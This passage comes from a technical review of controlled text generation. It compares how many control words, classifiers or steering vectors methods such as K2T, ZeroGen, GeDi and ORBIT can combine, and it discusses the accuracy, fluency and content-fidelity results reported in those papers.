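Whether a shorter, more accurate caption is also more faithful depends on what the user asked for. Rohrbach and colleagues note that captions are summaries, which nobody expects to list every object. If the task is a one-line caption, deleting a doubtful sentence improves fidelity because it removes a falsehood and breaks no requirement. In all three of these studies, however, LLaVA-1.5 had to describe the image in detail. A reply that omits four objects in ten is a worse detailed description than one that omits two in ten, even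 if nothing in it is false. For such a request, a fall in CHAIR is evidence of better fidelity only if recall holds up, as it does under moderate guidance and at w = 0.25.

Users also weigh the two kinds of failure differently. Mañas and colleagues note that a person with a visual impairment may need every statement about the surroundings to be true, while a developer who wants detailed captions as training data can tolerate some mistakes. However, Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which some visually impaired people preferred captions that covered more and others preferred captions that were more often correct.

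## How many control words can be added

Control words are the easiest control signals to add, because a new word only has to be put on a list, while a new classifier needs training and a new steering vector needs example texts. A list might hold the names of two objects in a photograph or forty cheerful adjectives. Most of the experiments below date from 2020 to 2023 and steer versions of GPT-2.

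### From a word to a shift in token scores

The usual method relies on *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with related meanings get similar lists. The systems below use a public set of embeddings called GloVe and compare two words by the cosine similarity of their lists.

K2T comes from *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation* by Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021). It gives each token v the score

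log p(v) + λ · max(0, cos(v, w))

where p(v) is the model's own probability for v, w is the control word and λ is the control strength. Suppose w is "happy" and λ is 5. "Happy" has a similarity of 1 to itself, so its score rises by 5, which multiplies its odds against an unrelated word by 148. If "glad" has a similarity of 0.6, its score rises by 3 and its odds by a factor of 20. Words with negative similarity keep their original scores.

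*Directed Beam Search* (Pascual, Egressy and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used the square of the similarity, which concentrates the increase on the control word and its closest neighbours. The logit of "glad" would rise by only 1.8, which multiplies the word's probability by about six before renormalisation.

### Combining a list into one shift

With several control words, each token has several similarities, and the program needs a rule for turning them into one shift. It can average them, add them up, pick one control word at random for each step, or use only the control word closest to the token. Suppose the control words are "river" and "money":

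| Token | Similarity to "river" | Similarity to "money" | Average | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| money | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| bank | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| stream | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.7 |

Averaging pushes "bank" harder than it pushes either control word. It favours tokens whose meanings fall between those of the control words, and these may concern a subject nobody asked for. Summing has the same fault, because the sum is the average times the number of control words. Pascual and colleagues therefore preferred the closest-word rule.

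Averaging also weakens the push as the list grows. If forty control words are unrelated to one another, each has an average similarity of 1/40 to the list, so at λ = 5 its score rises by 0.125 instead of 5. Summing the similarities keeps the increase at 5 for unrelated words but makes it larger for related ones. If five words have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, each word's total is 3 and its score rises by 15. Picking a word at random keeps the push at full size but keeps changing its target, so the model may write a phrase that leads up to "river" and then lose the push toward that word.

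Under the closest-word rule, no token's score can rise by more than λ, however long the list of control words is. Adding a control word either raises a token's shift or leaves it unchanged, so a longer list promotes more of the vocabulary. The next table shows the effect on one token choice, assuming that each control word starts with a probability of 0.1% and that no other token is similar to any of them.

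| Control words | λ | Probability of each | Probability of all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 | 5 | 6% | 60% |
| 40 | 5 | 2% | 86% |
| 1 | 10 | 96% | 96% |

Adding control words therefore has a different effect from increasing their strength. Doubling the strength makes one word almost certain, while lengthening the list keeps many words possible. But both take probability away from all the other words, including those the content needs. With forty control words at λ = 5, the rest of the vocabulary has 14% of the probability.

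### ZeroGen

Tu, Yang and Zhao (2023), in *ZEROGEN*, combined control words with an image. Their language model is a variant of GPT-2 that they first trained on the text of captions or news, without pictures. At each step, ZeroGen adds the word signal to the model's probabilities:

p′(v) = p(v) + τ · c(v)

Here c(v) is the similarity between v and the closest control word, and τ is the strength of the word signal. ZeroGen then shortlists the k tokens with the highest p′ and adds the image:

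S(v) = p′(v) + β · m(v)

where m(v) is the image score from MAGIC and β is its strength. A penalty for repetition and a beam search complete the method.

Both strengths change from token to token:

τ = min(D / 0.2, limit on τ)

β = min(V / 0.2, limit on β)

D is the average probability that the unsteered model gives to all or some of the control words. V is the average CLIP similarity between the image and the shortlisted words. If the control words average 4%, τ is 0.2, and if they average 0.4%, τ is 0.02. This keeps the word signal weak where control words are unlikely, an idea Tu and colleagues took from CAT-PAW's regulator.

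MAGIC draws its shortlist from the model's own most likely tokens, but ZeroGen draws it after the word signal has changed the ranking. In the news experiments the shortlist holds only five tokens. One control word can fill one of these places, or a few with its neighbours, but forty could fill all five, and the image could then only affect which sentiment word is chosen. This is probably one way a longer list of control words displaces content even when the largest push stays the same.

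### Words that name things in the picture

In captioning, an object detector supplied the control words, so they named things that were probably in the photograph. Tu and colleagues used one to five of these words and limited captions to 16 tokens. The table gives CIDEr scores on MS-COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of photographs with human captions.

| Control words | MS-COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
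| 0 | 51.7 | 24.1 |
| 1 | 55.4 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 55.9 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 56.5 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 57.0 | 27.2 |
| 5 | 57.1 | 27.3 |

On MS-COCO, the first control word adds 3.7 points and the next four together add 1.7. On Flickr30k, the score peaks at two words, although the later differences are too small to mean much without repeated runs. Using five words did not visibly harm content on either dataset, because the control words were themselves part of the content.

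The experiment may understate the effect of extra control words for two reasons. When the detector found fewer than five objects, ZeroGen used only those, so many "five-word" captions were generated with fewer control words. The formula for τ also averages over all the control words in this task. If the model gives the first object a probability of 20% and four others almost none, τ is 1 with the first word alone but 0.2 with all five. Adding words can therefore lower the control strength, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of words.

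Tu and colleagues suggest that too many control words confuse the system on easy tasks, where captions are short and vocabularies are small. The quality of the words may matter as much as their number. If a detector names an object that isn't in the image, that word pushes the caption toward a false statement, and adding more words creates more opportunities for this error. Such errors would lower the CIDEr score only slightly, and the study did not count invented objects.

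Whether the extra words helped at all depended on the pooling rule. With five words on MS-COCO, the closest-word rule scored 57.1, while random choice (55.5) and averaging (55.2) scored about the same as a single word. The closest-word rule also scored highest on Flickr30k, with 27.5 compared with 26.7 for both alternatives.

The changing strengths contributed more than the number of control words. With fixed strengths and one control word, CIDEr on MS-COCO was 49.7 instead of 55.4. Most of that gap came from fixing the strength of the image signal, since fixing only the word strength gave 54.4.

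In a related test, the language model had already learned a romantic or humorous style from training text, and the single control word again named an object. Adding the word raised CIDEr from 24.7 to 27.3 for romantic captions and from 28.3 to 30.5 for humorous ones. Because the model already had the style, all the control signals could be used for content.

### Sentiment words against the picture

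For news, the control words set the article's sentiment instead. The model received a headline and a press photograph and had to write a positive or negative article of up to 130 tokens. The control words came from public lists, one of happy words and one of negative words, and were unrelated to the photographs.

Tu and colleagues plotted results for sentiment word lists of different lengths. With longer lists, more articles had the right sentiment, but the CLIP score between article and photograph fell. They settled on 40 words, and they attribute the lower score to the model being less able to write about the image when there are more sentiment words. Adding object words to a caption had improved it, so the opposite result here depends on what the words mean as well as how many there are.

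Another experiment kept the 40 words and varied the limit on τ. A classifier labelled 63% of human-written news positive and 37% negative, and the accuracy gain is the increase over those figures in percentage points. CLIP scores here are on a scale of 100, and human articles average 23.4. These scores are more trustworthy than ConZIC's because they come from a different version of CLIP than the one that steered the text.

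| Target | Limit on τ | Accuracy gain | CLIP score | Distinct-2 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no control words | – | – | 21.2 | 95.3% | 10.8 |
| positive | 5 | 10.8 | 20.0 | 91.6% | 11.8 |
| | 8 | 22.1 | 18.1 | 72.0% | 12.2 |
| | 10 | 26.6 | 17.2 | 52.4% | 10.3 |
| negative | 5 | 11.3 | 21.6 | 93.0% | 11.7 |
| | 8 | 31.8 | 19.1 | 76.4% | 13.0 |
| | 10 | 51.3 | 18.8 | 52.1% | 11.5 |

Tu and colleagues chose a limit of 8 control words, at which 85% of the articles meant to be positive are positive. These articles have a CLIP score 3.1 points below that of articles without control words, a larger gap than the one between articles without control words and human-written articles. At a limit of 5, negative steering does not reduce relevance to the photograph.

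Perplexity for positive text is lowest at the strongest setting, a limit of 10 control words, where it is even lower than without control words. Tu and colleagues interpret this as a gain in fluency, but Distinct-2 suggests repetition instead, since nearly half of the two-word sequences are repeats. Tuning the system on accuracy and perplexity would select this limit, even though it produces the articles that are most repetitive and least related to their photographs.

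The limits are hard to interpret. For news, D averages over two control words, and their average probability cannot exceed 0.5, so the printed formula keeps τ at or below 2.5. Limits of 5, 8 and 10 should then give identical results. The sample command on the project's code page, *ZeroGen* by ImKeTT, has separate options for the threshold and the upper limit of the image strength, but it enters the limit on τ under an option named like the threshold. The program therefore probably uses the number differently from the formula. The three settings still run from weak to strong, but their values can't be assumed to carry over to another system.

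### What the articles look like

Individual articles show losses that don't appear in the averages. For the headline "Morrisons faces gloomy week", about a British supermarket chain, positive steering produced an article about an invented legal case and a fine of £2 million, to be paid under the "Good Friday Agreement on Good Friday". "Fine" and "good" are both positive words, but here "fine" means a penalty and "good" is part of a name. GloVe gives each word a single list of numbers whatever its sense, so steering can add positive words without making the article's mood positive.

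Control words do not always pull an article away from its subject. For a photograph headed "Hair today", MAGIC, without control words, produced an article about a woman convicted of stealing £1 million. The positive ZeroGen article is about hair, although it uses "beautiful" eight times. Some of this repetition may occur because ZeroGen keeps every control word on the list after the model has used it.

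Three annotators rated 100 articles from each system for fluency and for relevance to the photograph and headline, both out of 5. They also judged the sentiment. The comparison systems were MAGIC and MAGIC combined with PPLM.

| Target | System | Fluency | Relevance | Right sentiment | Opposite sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | MAGIC | 3.37 | 2.77 | 28.7% | 22.0% |
| | MAGIC with PPLM | 2.24 | 2.85 | 34.0% | 7.3% |
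| | ZeroGen | 3.38 | 2.94 | 80.0% | 10.7% |
| negative | MAGIC | 3.85 | 3.13 | 46.0% | 14.7% |
| | MAGIC with PPLM | 3.12 | 3.11 | 52.0% | 10.7% |
| | ZeroGen | 3.80 | 2.85 | 84.7% | 6.0% |

The gain in sentiment is far too large to be chance. For relevance, ZeroGen comes first with positive words and last with negative ones, the reverse of what one would expect from its CLIP scores. But the ratings are too noisy to show which system's articles are most relevant. Agreement between the annotators, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. MAGIC also gives a rough measure of the noise. It has no sentiment control, so its articles should be equally relevant in both halves of the table, but their relevance scores differ by 0.36, more than any two systems differ within either half.

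### Adding content words back

If sentiment words make an article less relevant to its photograph, adding words for the objects in the photograph might restore that relevance, as a relevance classifier would. Tu and colleagues tested this by putting both kinds of words in one list. The CLIP score rose from 18.1 to 19.4 for positive articles and from 19.1 to 19.7 for negative ones, as did distinct-2 for both. For negative articles, the accuracy gain fell from 31.8 to 29.8 points. Perplexity rose slightly in both cases.

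Tu and colleagues conclude that one list may serve two purposes poorly, and note that lowering the strength would also restore relevance. A rough comparison slightly favours the object words. Linear interpolation between the negative results at limits of 5 and 8 gives an accuracy gain of about 27 points at a CLIP score of 19.7, compared with 29.8 for the mixed list. The difference is small and comes from a single run. The mixed list recovered only about a quarter of the relevance lost under negative steering and about two fifths of that lost under positive steering.

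Under the closest-word rule, the two kinds of word compete at every step for the same five places. A system could avoid this by giving each list its own strength, or by promoting only words that fit both. *DECIDER*, by Xu, Lan and colleagues (2024), takes the second approach in a chat system with a given personality. Besides the personality's own keywords, it promotes words linked to both the personality and the user's last message in ConceptNet, a public database of relations between concepts. A character who likes pets is then less likely to turn every conversation to pets.

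### Words that must appear

A mood list works if any of its words appear, but a user may need every word on a list to appear, which K2T can guarantee. Pascual and colleagues tested K2T on GPT-2 Large with 50 sets of five unrelated common words, such as "guide", "jump", "eight", "row" and "settle". The model started without a prompt and had 90 tokens to use all five.

They first compared shifting only the control words with shifting their neighbours too, keeping the strength constant. In each pair of figures, the first is for the control words alone. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences that are repeats.

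| λ | Control words that appeared | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 34.6 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 4.4%, 12.2% | 34.5, 29.8 | 3.7%, 3.3% |
| 10 | 52.0%, 72.6% | 46.7, 44.8 | 7.2%, 8.7% |
| 20 | 84.4%, 95.1% | 225.9, 99.3 | 33.0%, 13.4% |

Promoting neighbours makes the control words more likely to appear and does less damage at high strength, because the model can lead up to "row" with other words about water or boats. Xu and colleagues similarly criticise methods that target the required words directly, because these can produce correct but rarely used phrases such as "wheeled bike". *DECIDER* promotes words connected to the targets in ConceptNet, such as "learning" for "classroom", which similarity in meaning alone might miss.

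No constant strength made all the words appear, so K2T raises it on a schedule. If the last control word appeared at token s, and n words are still missing, the strength at token t of a text with T tokens is

λ(t) = λ₀ · e^(c(t − s) / (T − n − s))

When only n tokens are left, λ becomes infinite and the model must write the missing words one after another. With λ₀ = 5 and c = 2, and no control word used yet, λ would rise from 5 to about 14 halfway through a 90-token text and to 36 just before it becomes infinite. Each time a control word appears, it leaves the list and λ drops back to λ₀. Pascual and colleagues suggest a much larger c, such as 100, but by the printed formula that would push λ past 50 at the second token. The first control word in their sample text is the eleventh word, so their program probably raised λ more slowly.

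With the schedule and λ₀ = 5, all the words appeared at a perplexity of 58 and a repetition rate of 3.5%, better on all three counts than a constant strength of 20. Starting higher was worse: at λ₀ = 15, perplexity was 110 and repetition 10.5%. The pooling rule again made a large difference:

| Rule | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| closest word | 58.4 | 3.5% |
| sum over all words | 39.7 | 30.0% |
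| random word at each step | 66.9 | 1.5% |
| one word at a time, in a fixed order | 61.7 | 3.4% |

The sum has the lowest perplexity and by far the most repetition, the same trap as ZeroGen's strongest setting.

None of this measures content fidelity, because the model had no prompt and so no content to preserve. It could write about any subject that fit the words. For example, it wrote a report on budget cuts in Ontario when given "search", "major", "string", "cost" and "village".

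*Directed Beam Search* attempted the same task a year earlier, starting from "It is". It works on one control word at a time, in a fixed order. The model writes several versions of the next few tokens, and the program keeps those that have low perplexity and contain the word, preferably only once. The share of control words that appeared was 84% at λ = 15, 86% at λ = 20 and 84% at λ = 25, but it dropped quickly when λ was below 15. Perplexity stayed between 12 and 17 throughout.

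These are shares of all the control words across the texts, so even at 86%, as few as 30% of the texts may contain all five words. Some of the texts that do contain all five don't keep to one subject. One moves from cost-effectiveness to thanks for a pleasant summer spent at "the controls of the nose cone".

How often the program stopped to choose mattered more than small changes in strength. When it stopped every two tokens, perplexity was as low as 6, but at most 78% of the control words appeared. Stopping every ten tokens raised that to as much as 93%, but perplexity was higher and the texts were longer.

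### Readers' judgments of forced words

In the first of two human evaluations by Pascual and colleagues, 30 people compared stories that K2T and two earlier systems wrote from five keywords. They chose K2T most often for fluency, consistency, creativity and overall quality. Much of this advantage may come from K2T's better language model, GPT-2 Large, since the other two systems used models with about 63 million weights, less than a tenth as many.

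The second study comes closer to testing fidelity. GPT-2 received the first 30 words of each of ten real news articles and keywords from the rest of the article, about one for every ten words of text. Groups of 30 people rated the results, the original articles and articles from unsteered GPT-2 on a seven-point scale. K2T's articles scored less than 0.6 points below the originals on every quality. Pascual and colleagues report in their results that K2T beat unsteered GPT-2 on consistency and overall quality, but their conclusion says there was no statistical difference on either. By both accounts, inserting the keywords did not make the articles noticeably worse.

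This is a favourable case because the keywords came from the real continuation and agreed with the opening. They may also have helped by breaking up loops, since 11.5% of four-word sequences in the unsteered articles were repeats, compared with 1.0% in K2T's. The raters judged whether a text contradicted itself, not whether it was true. For example, K2T had to include "resignation" in an article about Egypt's new constitution. In the original, the word refers to President Mubarak, but K2T's version mentions the resignation of Mohammed Morsi in July 2011, a year before he took office.

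Long lists also forced words into odd places. An article on oil taxes in Alaska had to include 16 control words, among them "message", and it ends by calling the state home to the world's largest "crude oil messageboard".

*Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* (2025) notes that most work on required words used small models, and that larger models can already follow lists of such words well. However, when *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (2024) put required words in the prompts of five chat models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, all of them succeeded less often as the list grew, though the GPT models did better than the Llama models.

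### Why there is no single safe number

Agreement between the control words and the content explains ZeroGen's and K2T's results better than the number of words does. The same should hold when the content is a source text. *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization* (2025) reweights token scores to focus summaries on a chosen topic and recommends this as a low-compute alternative to fine-tuning. Adding words for a topic should do little harm if the source covers it, but would encourage the model to make up content if the source barely mentions it.

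Text length limits the number of control words only when the words must appear. Five required words in a 90-token text leave 17 other tokens per word, but in a 16-token caption they would leave about two. Even one required word can be hard to include in a short text. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) has Gemma-2B write 30-token texts that must contain "amazing", which the unsteered model rarely writes. A mood list has no such limit because its words need not appear, but it acts at every step, so a longer text gives it more chances to change the subject. ImKeTT's page recommends the same 40 words for 64-token articles as the paper used for articles of up to 130 tokens, but gives no separate results for the shorter length.

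Adding control words also raises their total probability unless the strength λ is lowered. In the earlier example, a single control word had a probability of 13% at λ = 5. To hold ten such words to 13% in total, λ would have to fall to 2.7. In general, as long as the control words are individually rare, λ must fall by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in their number. A fair test of how many words can be added would lower λ in this way, but neither ZeroGen's experiments nor K2T's did. The adjustment suits a mood list, where any of the words will do. It works badly for required words, because each of the ten would have a probability of only 1.3% at a given step, and some might never appear.

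## How many classifiers or steering vectors can be combined

Each classifier or steering vector usually stands for one attribute, so a text steered by three of them has to show all three attributes. By contrast, steering with a list of forty happy words succeeds if any of them appear. Adding a classifier or vector whose signal overlaps with the others works much like raising the control strength. Conflicting signals can cancel each other or push the model toward a kind of text it rarely writes.

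### Three classifiers at once

*Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) reports results for several methods when controlling one attribute and three at once. The texts continue the 35 short openings from the PPLM experiments. The single-attribute tests cover two sentiments, four news topics and the absence of toxic language. In the three-attribute test, each text had to combine a sentiment with a topic and be non-toxic, which gives eight combinations and 1,400 texts per method.

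In each cell below, the first figure is for one attribute and the second for three. Classifiers judged the accuracy.

| Method | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 80.0% → 64.7% | 70.6% → 63.5% | 93.2% → 84.9% | 63.2 → 62.6 |
| GeDi | 82.3% → 76.1% | 83.2% → 73.8% | 94.9% → 94.2% | 81.6 → 116.6 |
| Mix and Match | 82.8% → 73.5% | 75.6% → 69.9% | 96.9% → 95.8% | 65.2 → 63.0 |

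GeDi loses both control and fluency, and the paper suggests that its signals may conflict. PPLM loses more control on sentiment, but its perplexity barely changes. Conflict could also explain this result, since PPLM's gradients would have a weaker combined effect if they partly cancelled, reducing accuracy while preserving fluency.

The separate accuracies make the combined result look better than it is. GeDi averages 76.1%, 73.8% and 94.2% on the three attributes, so the share of its texts with all three could be anywhere from 44% to 74%. The third signal, which steers away from toxicity, also contributes little because these openings rarely lead to toxic text.

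### Texts that have every attribute are rare

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, trace the problem to how texts are distributed. If every text is a point on a map, typical positive texts cluster in one region and typical business news in another, and the few texts that are both lie at the edges of the two clusters. Averaging two control signals steers the model toward the midpoint between the clusters, where there may be no positive business news.

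Their results for GeDi show how much depends on the pairing:

| Topic | Topic accuracy, alone | With negative sentiment | With positive sentiment | Texts judged positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 73.4% | 80.0% | 61.4% | 53.7% |
| Sports | 85.7% | 74.8% | 74.3% | 60.5% |
| Business | 75.7% | 75.7% | 54.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | 98.0% | 80.1% | 90.2% | 72.3% |

Adding negative sentiment to business news does not lower topic accuracy, while adding positive sentiment reduces it by 21 points. Gu and colleagues point out that business and world news is often bad because it covers events such as wars, famines and inflation. Based on the last two figures in the business row, as few as 12% of the texts steered toward positive business news may have been both positive and about business.

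Their own system searches for the thin edges. It trains an encoder that places example texts on such a map, and a small network that turns any point on the map into a prefix for the frozen model. It finds a target point by repeatedly averaging the K nearest examples of each attribute. Average accuracy is 75.5% with K at 5,000, where the search reduces to the midpoint between the clusters, and 87.4% with K at 200. Both runs use the same attributes and trained parts, so the gain of about 12 points comes from choosing a better target. For positive business news, topic accuracy reached 91.7%.

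Combining attributes still lowers accuracy, even with better targeting. The 2022 density paper's own trained method does even better, but its sentiment accuracy falls from 97.1% with one attribute to 88.0% with three, and its topic accuracy falls from 95.9% to 87.4%.

GeDi's text may read better than its rise in perplexity suggests. Gu and colleagues had three people rate the three-attribute texts, and GeDi scored 3.08 out of 5 for fluency, while a prefix method with less than half GeDi's perplexity scored 2.26. Neither study measured whether a text still fitted its opening, so the experiments show the effects on attributes and fluency but not on content.

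### Overlapping prompts

A steering signal can also carry an unintended second attribute. *Palette of Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one model that writes formally and another that writes like a child. The child's tone is informal, so adding the two models' log-probabilities weakens the formality.

One test on Llama 2 7B combined two signals, each from the same frozen model with a different instruction in front of the text. One instruction asked for a non-toxic film review with slightly negative sentiment, and the other asked for a very positive review. The average sentiment score was 0.533 with the ordinary weighted sum of log-probabilities and 0.556 with Palette, which gives each signal a weight that changes from token to token.

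A third instruction, for a child's tone with some negative sentiment, lowered these averages only to about 0.527 and 0.552. This is weak evidence that three signals combine safely, because the test scored only sentiment and the child's tone may have disappeared. The built-in conflict was also mild, since raising the non-toxicity signal from a tenth of the other signal's strength to equal strength lowered the ordinary sum's sentiment score by less than 0.01.

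Palette's perplexity was 6.6, compared with 15.5 for the ordinary sum. Part of that drop may come from the weighting formula. In the version Yang and colleagues ran, the formula multiplies a token's log-probability by about 2.4 if the token is near-certain, rising to 3 if it is very unlikely. Because log-probabilities are negative, this makes unlikely tokens even less likely, much as a lower temperature would.

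### Forty numerical targets

The largest number of targets set at once comes from a task with no subject to preserve. *LingGen* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) sets targets for up to 40 measurable features of a text, such as its number of words, its number of clauses and the age at which people usually learn its vocabulary. It takes the targets from a real text and measures the squared error after scaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1. Two unrelated texts would have an average error of about 2, and the unsteered model, OPT with 350 million weights, scores almost exactly that. A text with every feature at its average value would score about 1.

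| Method | 1 target | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered OPT | 1.96 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| BOLT | 1.24 | 1.96 | 2.19 | 2.42 | 2.59 |
| Guided Decoding | 5.56 | 2.21 | 3.83 | 3.87 | 3.24 |
| LingGen (trained) | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

BOLT leaves the model frozen and adds biases to its token scores, adjusting the biases to reduce both the error and the perplexity. It does much better than no steering with one target, about as well with five, and worse with ten or more. Guided Decoding, an adaptation of FUDGE, does worse than no steering at every number of targets. Its error varies erratically and is largest with one target, so the number of targets can't fully explain its poor results.

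Elgaar and Amiri tested four other frozen-model methods only with all 40 targets because the methods required so much computation. Three of them had larger errors than the unsteered model, including PPLM, whose error was 5.99. Mix and Match reduced the error to 1.58 but raised perplexity to 165, from 12.7 without steering. All these methods used a separate network to estimate the features. The error predicted by that network had a correlation of 0.8 with the true error, so the network may account for some of the failure.

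Elgaar and Amiri trained LingGen, the system in the last row of the table, to follow targets directly, using 6.8 million texts and hiding a random selection of the targets each time so that it would learn to work with any subset. Its success with 40 targets therefore doesn't show that a frozen model can take 40 added signals. Its error falls slightly at the highest target counts, perhaps because related features constrain one another. In a separate test with 20 targets at a time, fixing the number of sentences made it easier to match the target number of words per sentence, while fixing the share of unique words made it harder to match the target length.

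LingGen's average error of 1.08 is no better than that of the hypothetical text whose features are all average. But LingGen misses the target length by only 1.8 words on average, compared with 14.1 for the unsteered model, so it must be making large errors on some other features.

### The length and direction of a sum of vectors

With steering vectors, simple geometry predicts much of the trouble. Suppose k vectors all have length s and every pair has the same cosine c, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and negative for opposing ones. The squared length of their sum is ks² from the vectors themselves plus k(k − 1)cs² from the pairs, so the sum has length

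s√(k + k(k − 1)c)

The sum moves the activations by a different amount, s(1 + (k − 1)c), along each attribute's own direction. The table gives both amounts for s = 1. The last column shows how far the activations move along each attribute's direction if the user scales the whole sum back to length 1 to protect the text.

| Vectors | Cosine | Length of the sum | Push along each attribute | Same, with the sum scaled to 1 |
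|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −0.45 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 0.7 |

When vectors point in similar directions, the total push grows quickly and less of the content is preserved. In the earlier rescaling example, one vector as long as the activations and perpendicular to them left the content at 71% of its former size. Three such vectors leave it at 50% if they are perpendicular to one another, and at 38% if their cosine is 0.46. When vectors oppose one another, their sum is short and harmless to the content, but it hardly moves any of the attributes. Independent vectors fall between these cases. If the total push is held constant, each of ten attributes can get only a third of the push that a single attribute would get alone.

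Real steering vectors also differ in length. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found that the longest of their personality trait vectors was 2.8 times the length of the shortest at layer 7 of Llama 3.2 3B. If two perpendicular vectors differ that much, their sum has a cosine of 0.94 with the longer one and 0.34 with the shorter one, so it points mostly in the longer one's direction. The trait with the longest vector varies by layer. Scaling all the vectors to the same length removes this imbalance, but vectors of equal length may still affect the text unequally.

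The cosines of −0.45 (between "concise" and "expert") and 0.46 (between "casual" and "empathetic") in the table also come from that model, at layer 14. Both are plausible, since expert answers tend to be long and empathetic answers tend to be chatty.

### One to five vectors in ORBIT

ORBIT replaces the sum with a single rotation. It first finds the small set of directions that the chosen attributes occupy and splits each token's activations into a part inside that set and a part outside it. It leaves the outside part unchanged and turns the inside part toward the wanted attributes without changing its length, giving most weight to the attributes that the activations currently point away from. If a token scores −3 on empathy and −4 on humour, and the two directions are perpendicular, the rotation moves it to 3 and 4. The total length doesn't change, so rescaling can't shrink the content.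 An optional extra push, the *boost*, strengthens attributes that are barely present but removes that guarantee.

Ghasemi and colleagues used questions from two collections, ToneBank and TraitFactory. ToneBank's five tones are expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise. From TraitFactory they used deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. They tested every combination of one, two or three attributes. GPT-4o mini scored each attribute from 0 to 10 and coherence from 0 to 100. Coherence includes responding to the question, so an answer on the wrong subject should lose marks, but the score doesn't separate lost content from bad grammar.

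Their main measure is a balanced gain: the geometric mean of the changes in the attribute scores, positive only if every attribute improves. Changes of +4 and +1 give 2, and changes of +4 and −1 give −2. These are the results for the tones on Llama 3.2 3B:

| Tones | Unsteered score | Score, addition | Score, ORBIT | Balanced gain, addition | Balanced gain, ORBIT | Coherence, addition | Coherence, ORBIT |
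|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.11 | +2.52 | +2.76 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| 2 | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 | +0.44 | +0.81 | 86.2 | 88.0 |
| 3 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 | −0.13 | +0.02 | 86.1 | 88.0 |

Under plain addition, coherence barely falls as more tones are combined, but the balanced gain disappears. This happens because Ghasemi and colleagues tuned each combination to the largest strength that kept coherence acceptable. If three vectors damage the text more than one does, this tuning results in a lower strength, which reduces control.

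The drop in balanced gain may overstate the loss of control. The measure gets stricter as attributes are added. If each attribute had an independent 80% chance of improving, all of them would improve 80% of the time with one attribute and 51% with three. The unsteered scores also rise with the number of tones, although each tone appears equally often at every count. The judge apparently gives higher scores when a request lists several tones, which leaves less room for improvement. But the ordinary gain over the unsteered model also falls, from 1.95 to 0.66 to 0.27 under addition, so the loss of control is real.

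ORBIT does better than addition here but does not solve the problem. With three tones, its balanced gain is practically zero, and the weakest tone falls by about one point under either method. ORBIT does much better with the personality traits. On the same model, its balanced gain is 4.36 for one trait, 2.32 for two and 0.99 for three, compared with 2.30, 0.49 and 0.11 for addition.

A strength sweep with pairs of traits on Qwen2.5 7B shows effects that are not visible after tuning. The sweep varies a multiplier, which scales the vectors in vector addition and the boost in ORBIT.

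| Multiplier | Trait score, addition | Coherence, addition | Trait score, ORBIT | Coherence, ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 92.9 | 2.43 | 86.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | 90.1 | 2.99 | 85.5 |
| 1 | 2.02 | 45.8 | 3.51 | 82.2 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 6.0 | 4.12 | 56.6 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.0 | 4.07 | 30.5 |

Adding two trait vectors together makes the text incoherent before either trait gets noticeably stronger. A single trait vector works on this model, raising the average score from 1.29 to 2.89 at a coherence of 84, so the failure comes from combining two. Some of the pairs, such as evil and empathy, are hard for any method to produce together. ORBIT stays coherent for longer as the boost increases, but doubling the boost from 1 to 2 still lowers its coherence by 26 points.

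Ghasemi and colleagues also tried combining four and five tones on Llama 3.1 8B. ORBIT scored 5.16 with four tones and 4.90 with five, while addition scored 4.64 and 4.58. ORBIT's coherence was 85.5 with four tones and 81.6 with five, compared with about 87 for addition. The paper gives no unsteered scores for these counts. The unsteered model scored 5.16 with three tones, so if its score stayed near that level, ORBIT was no better than the unsteered model with four tones and worse with five.

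Two vectors can work very well together. When ORBIT raised "casual" and suppressed "expert" on Llama 3.2 3B, the casual score rose from 1.5 to 8.2 and the expert score fell from 7.3 to 1.4, while coherence fell from 95 to 84. With "concise" and "expert", which conflict, it raised the scores by only 0.6 and 0.2 points.

### Correlated attributes and the order of steering

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, look at two attributes that a therapist's chatbot would need to keep apart. It should be warm toward patients without being sycophantic. In Llama 2 7B Chat the two directions are similar, so pushing against one pushes against the other. The figures are percentages of multiple-choice answers that show each trait:

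| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
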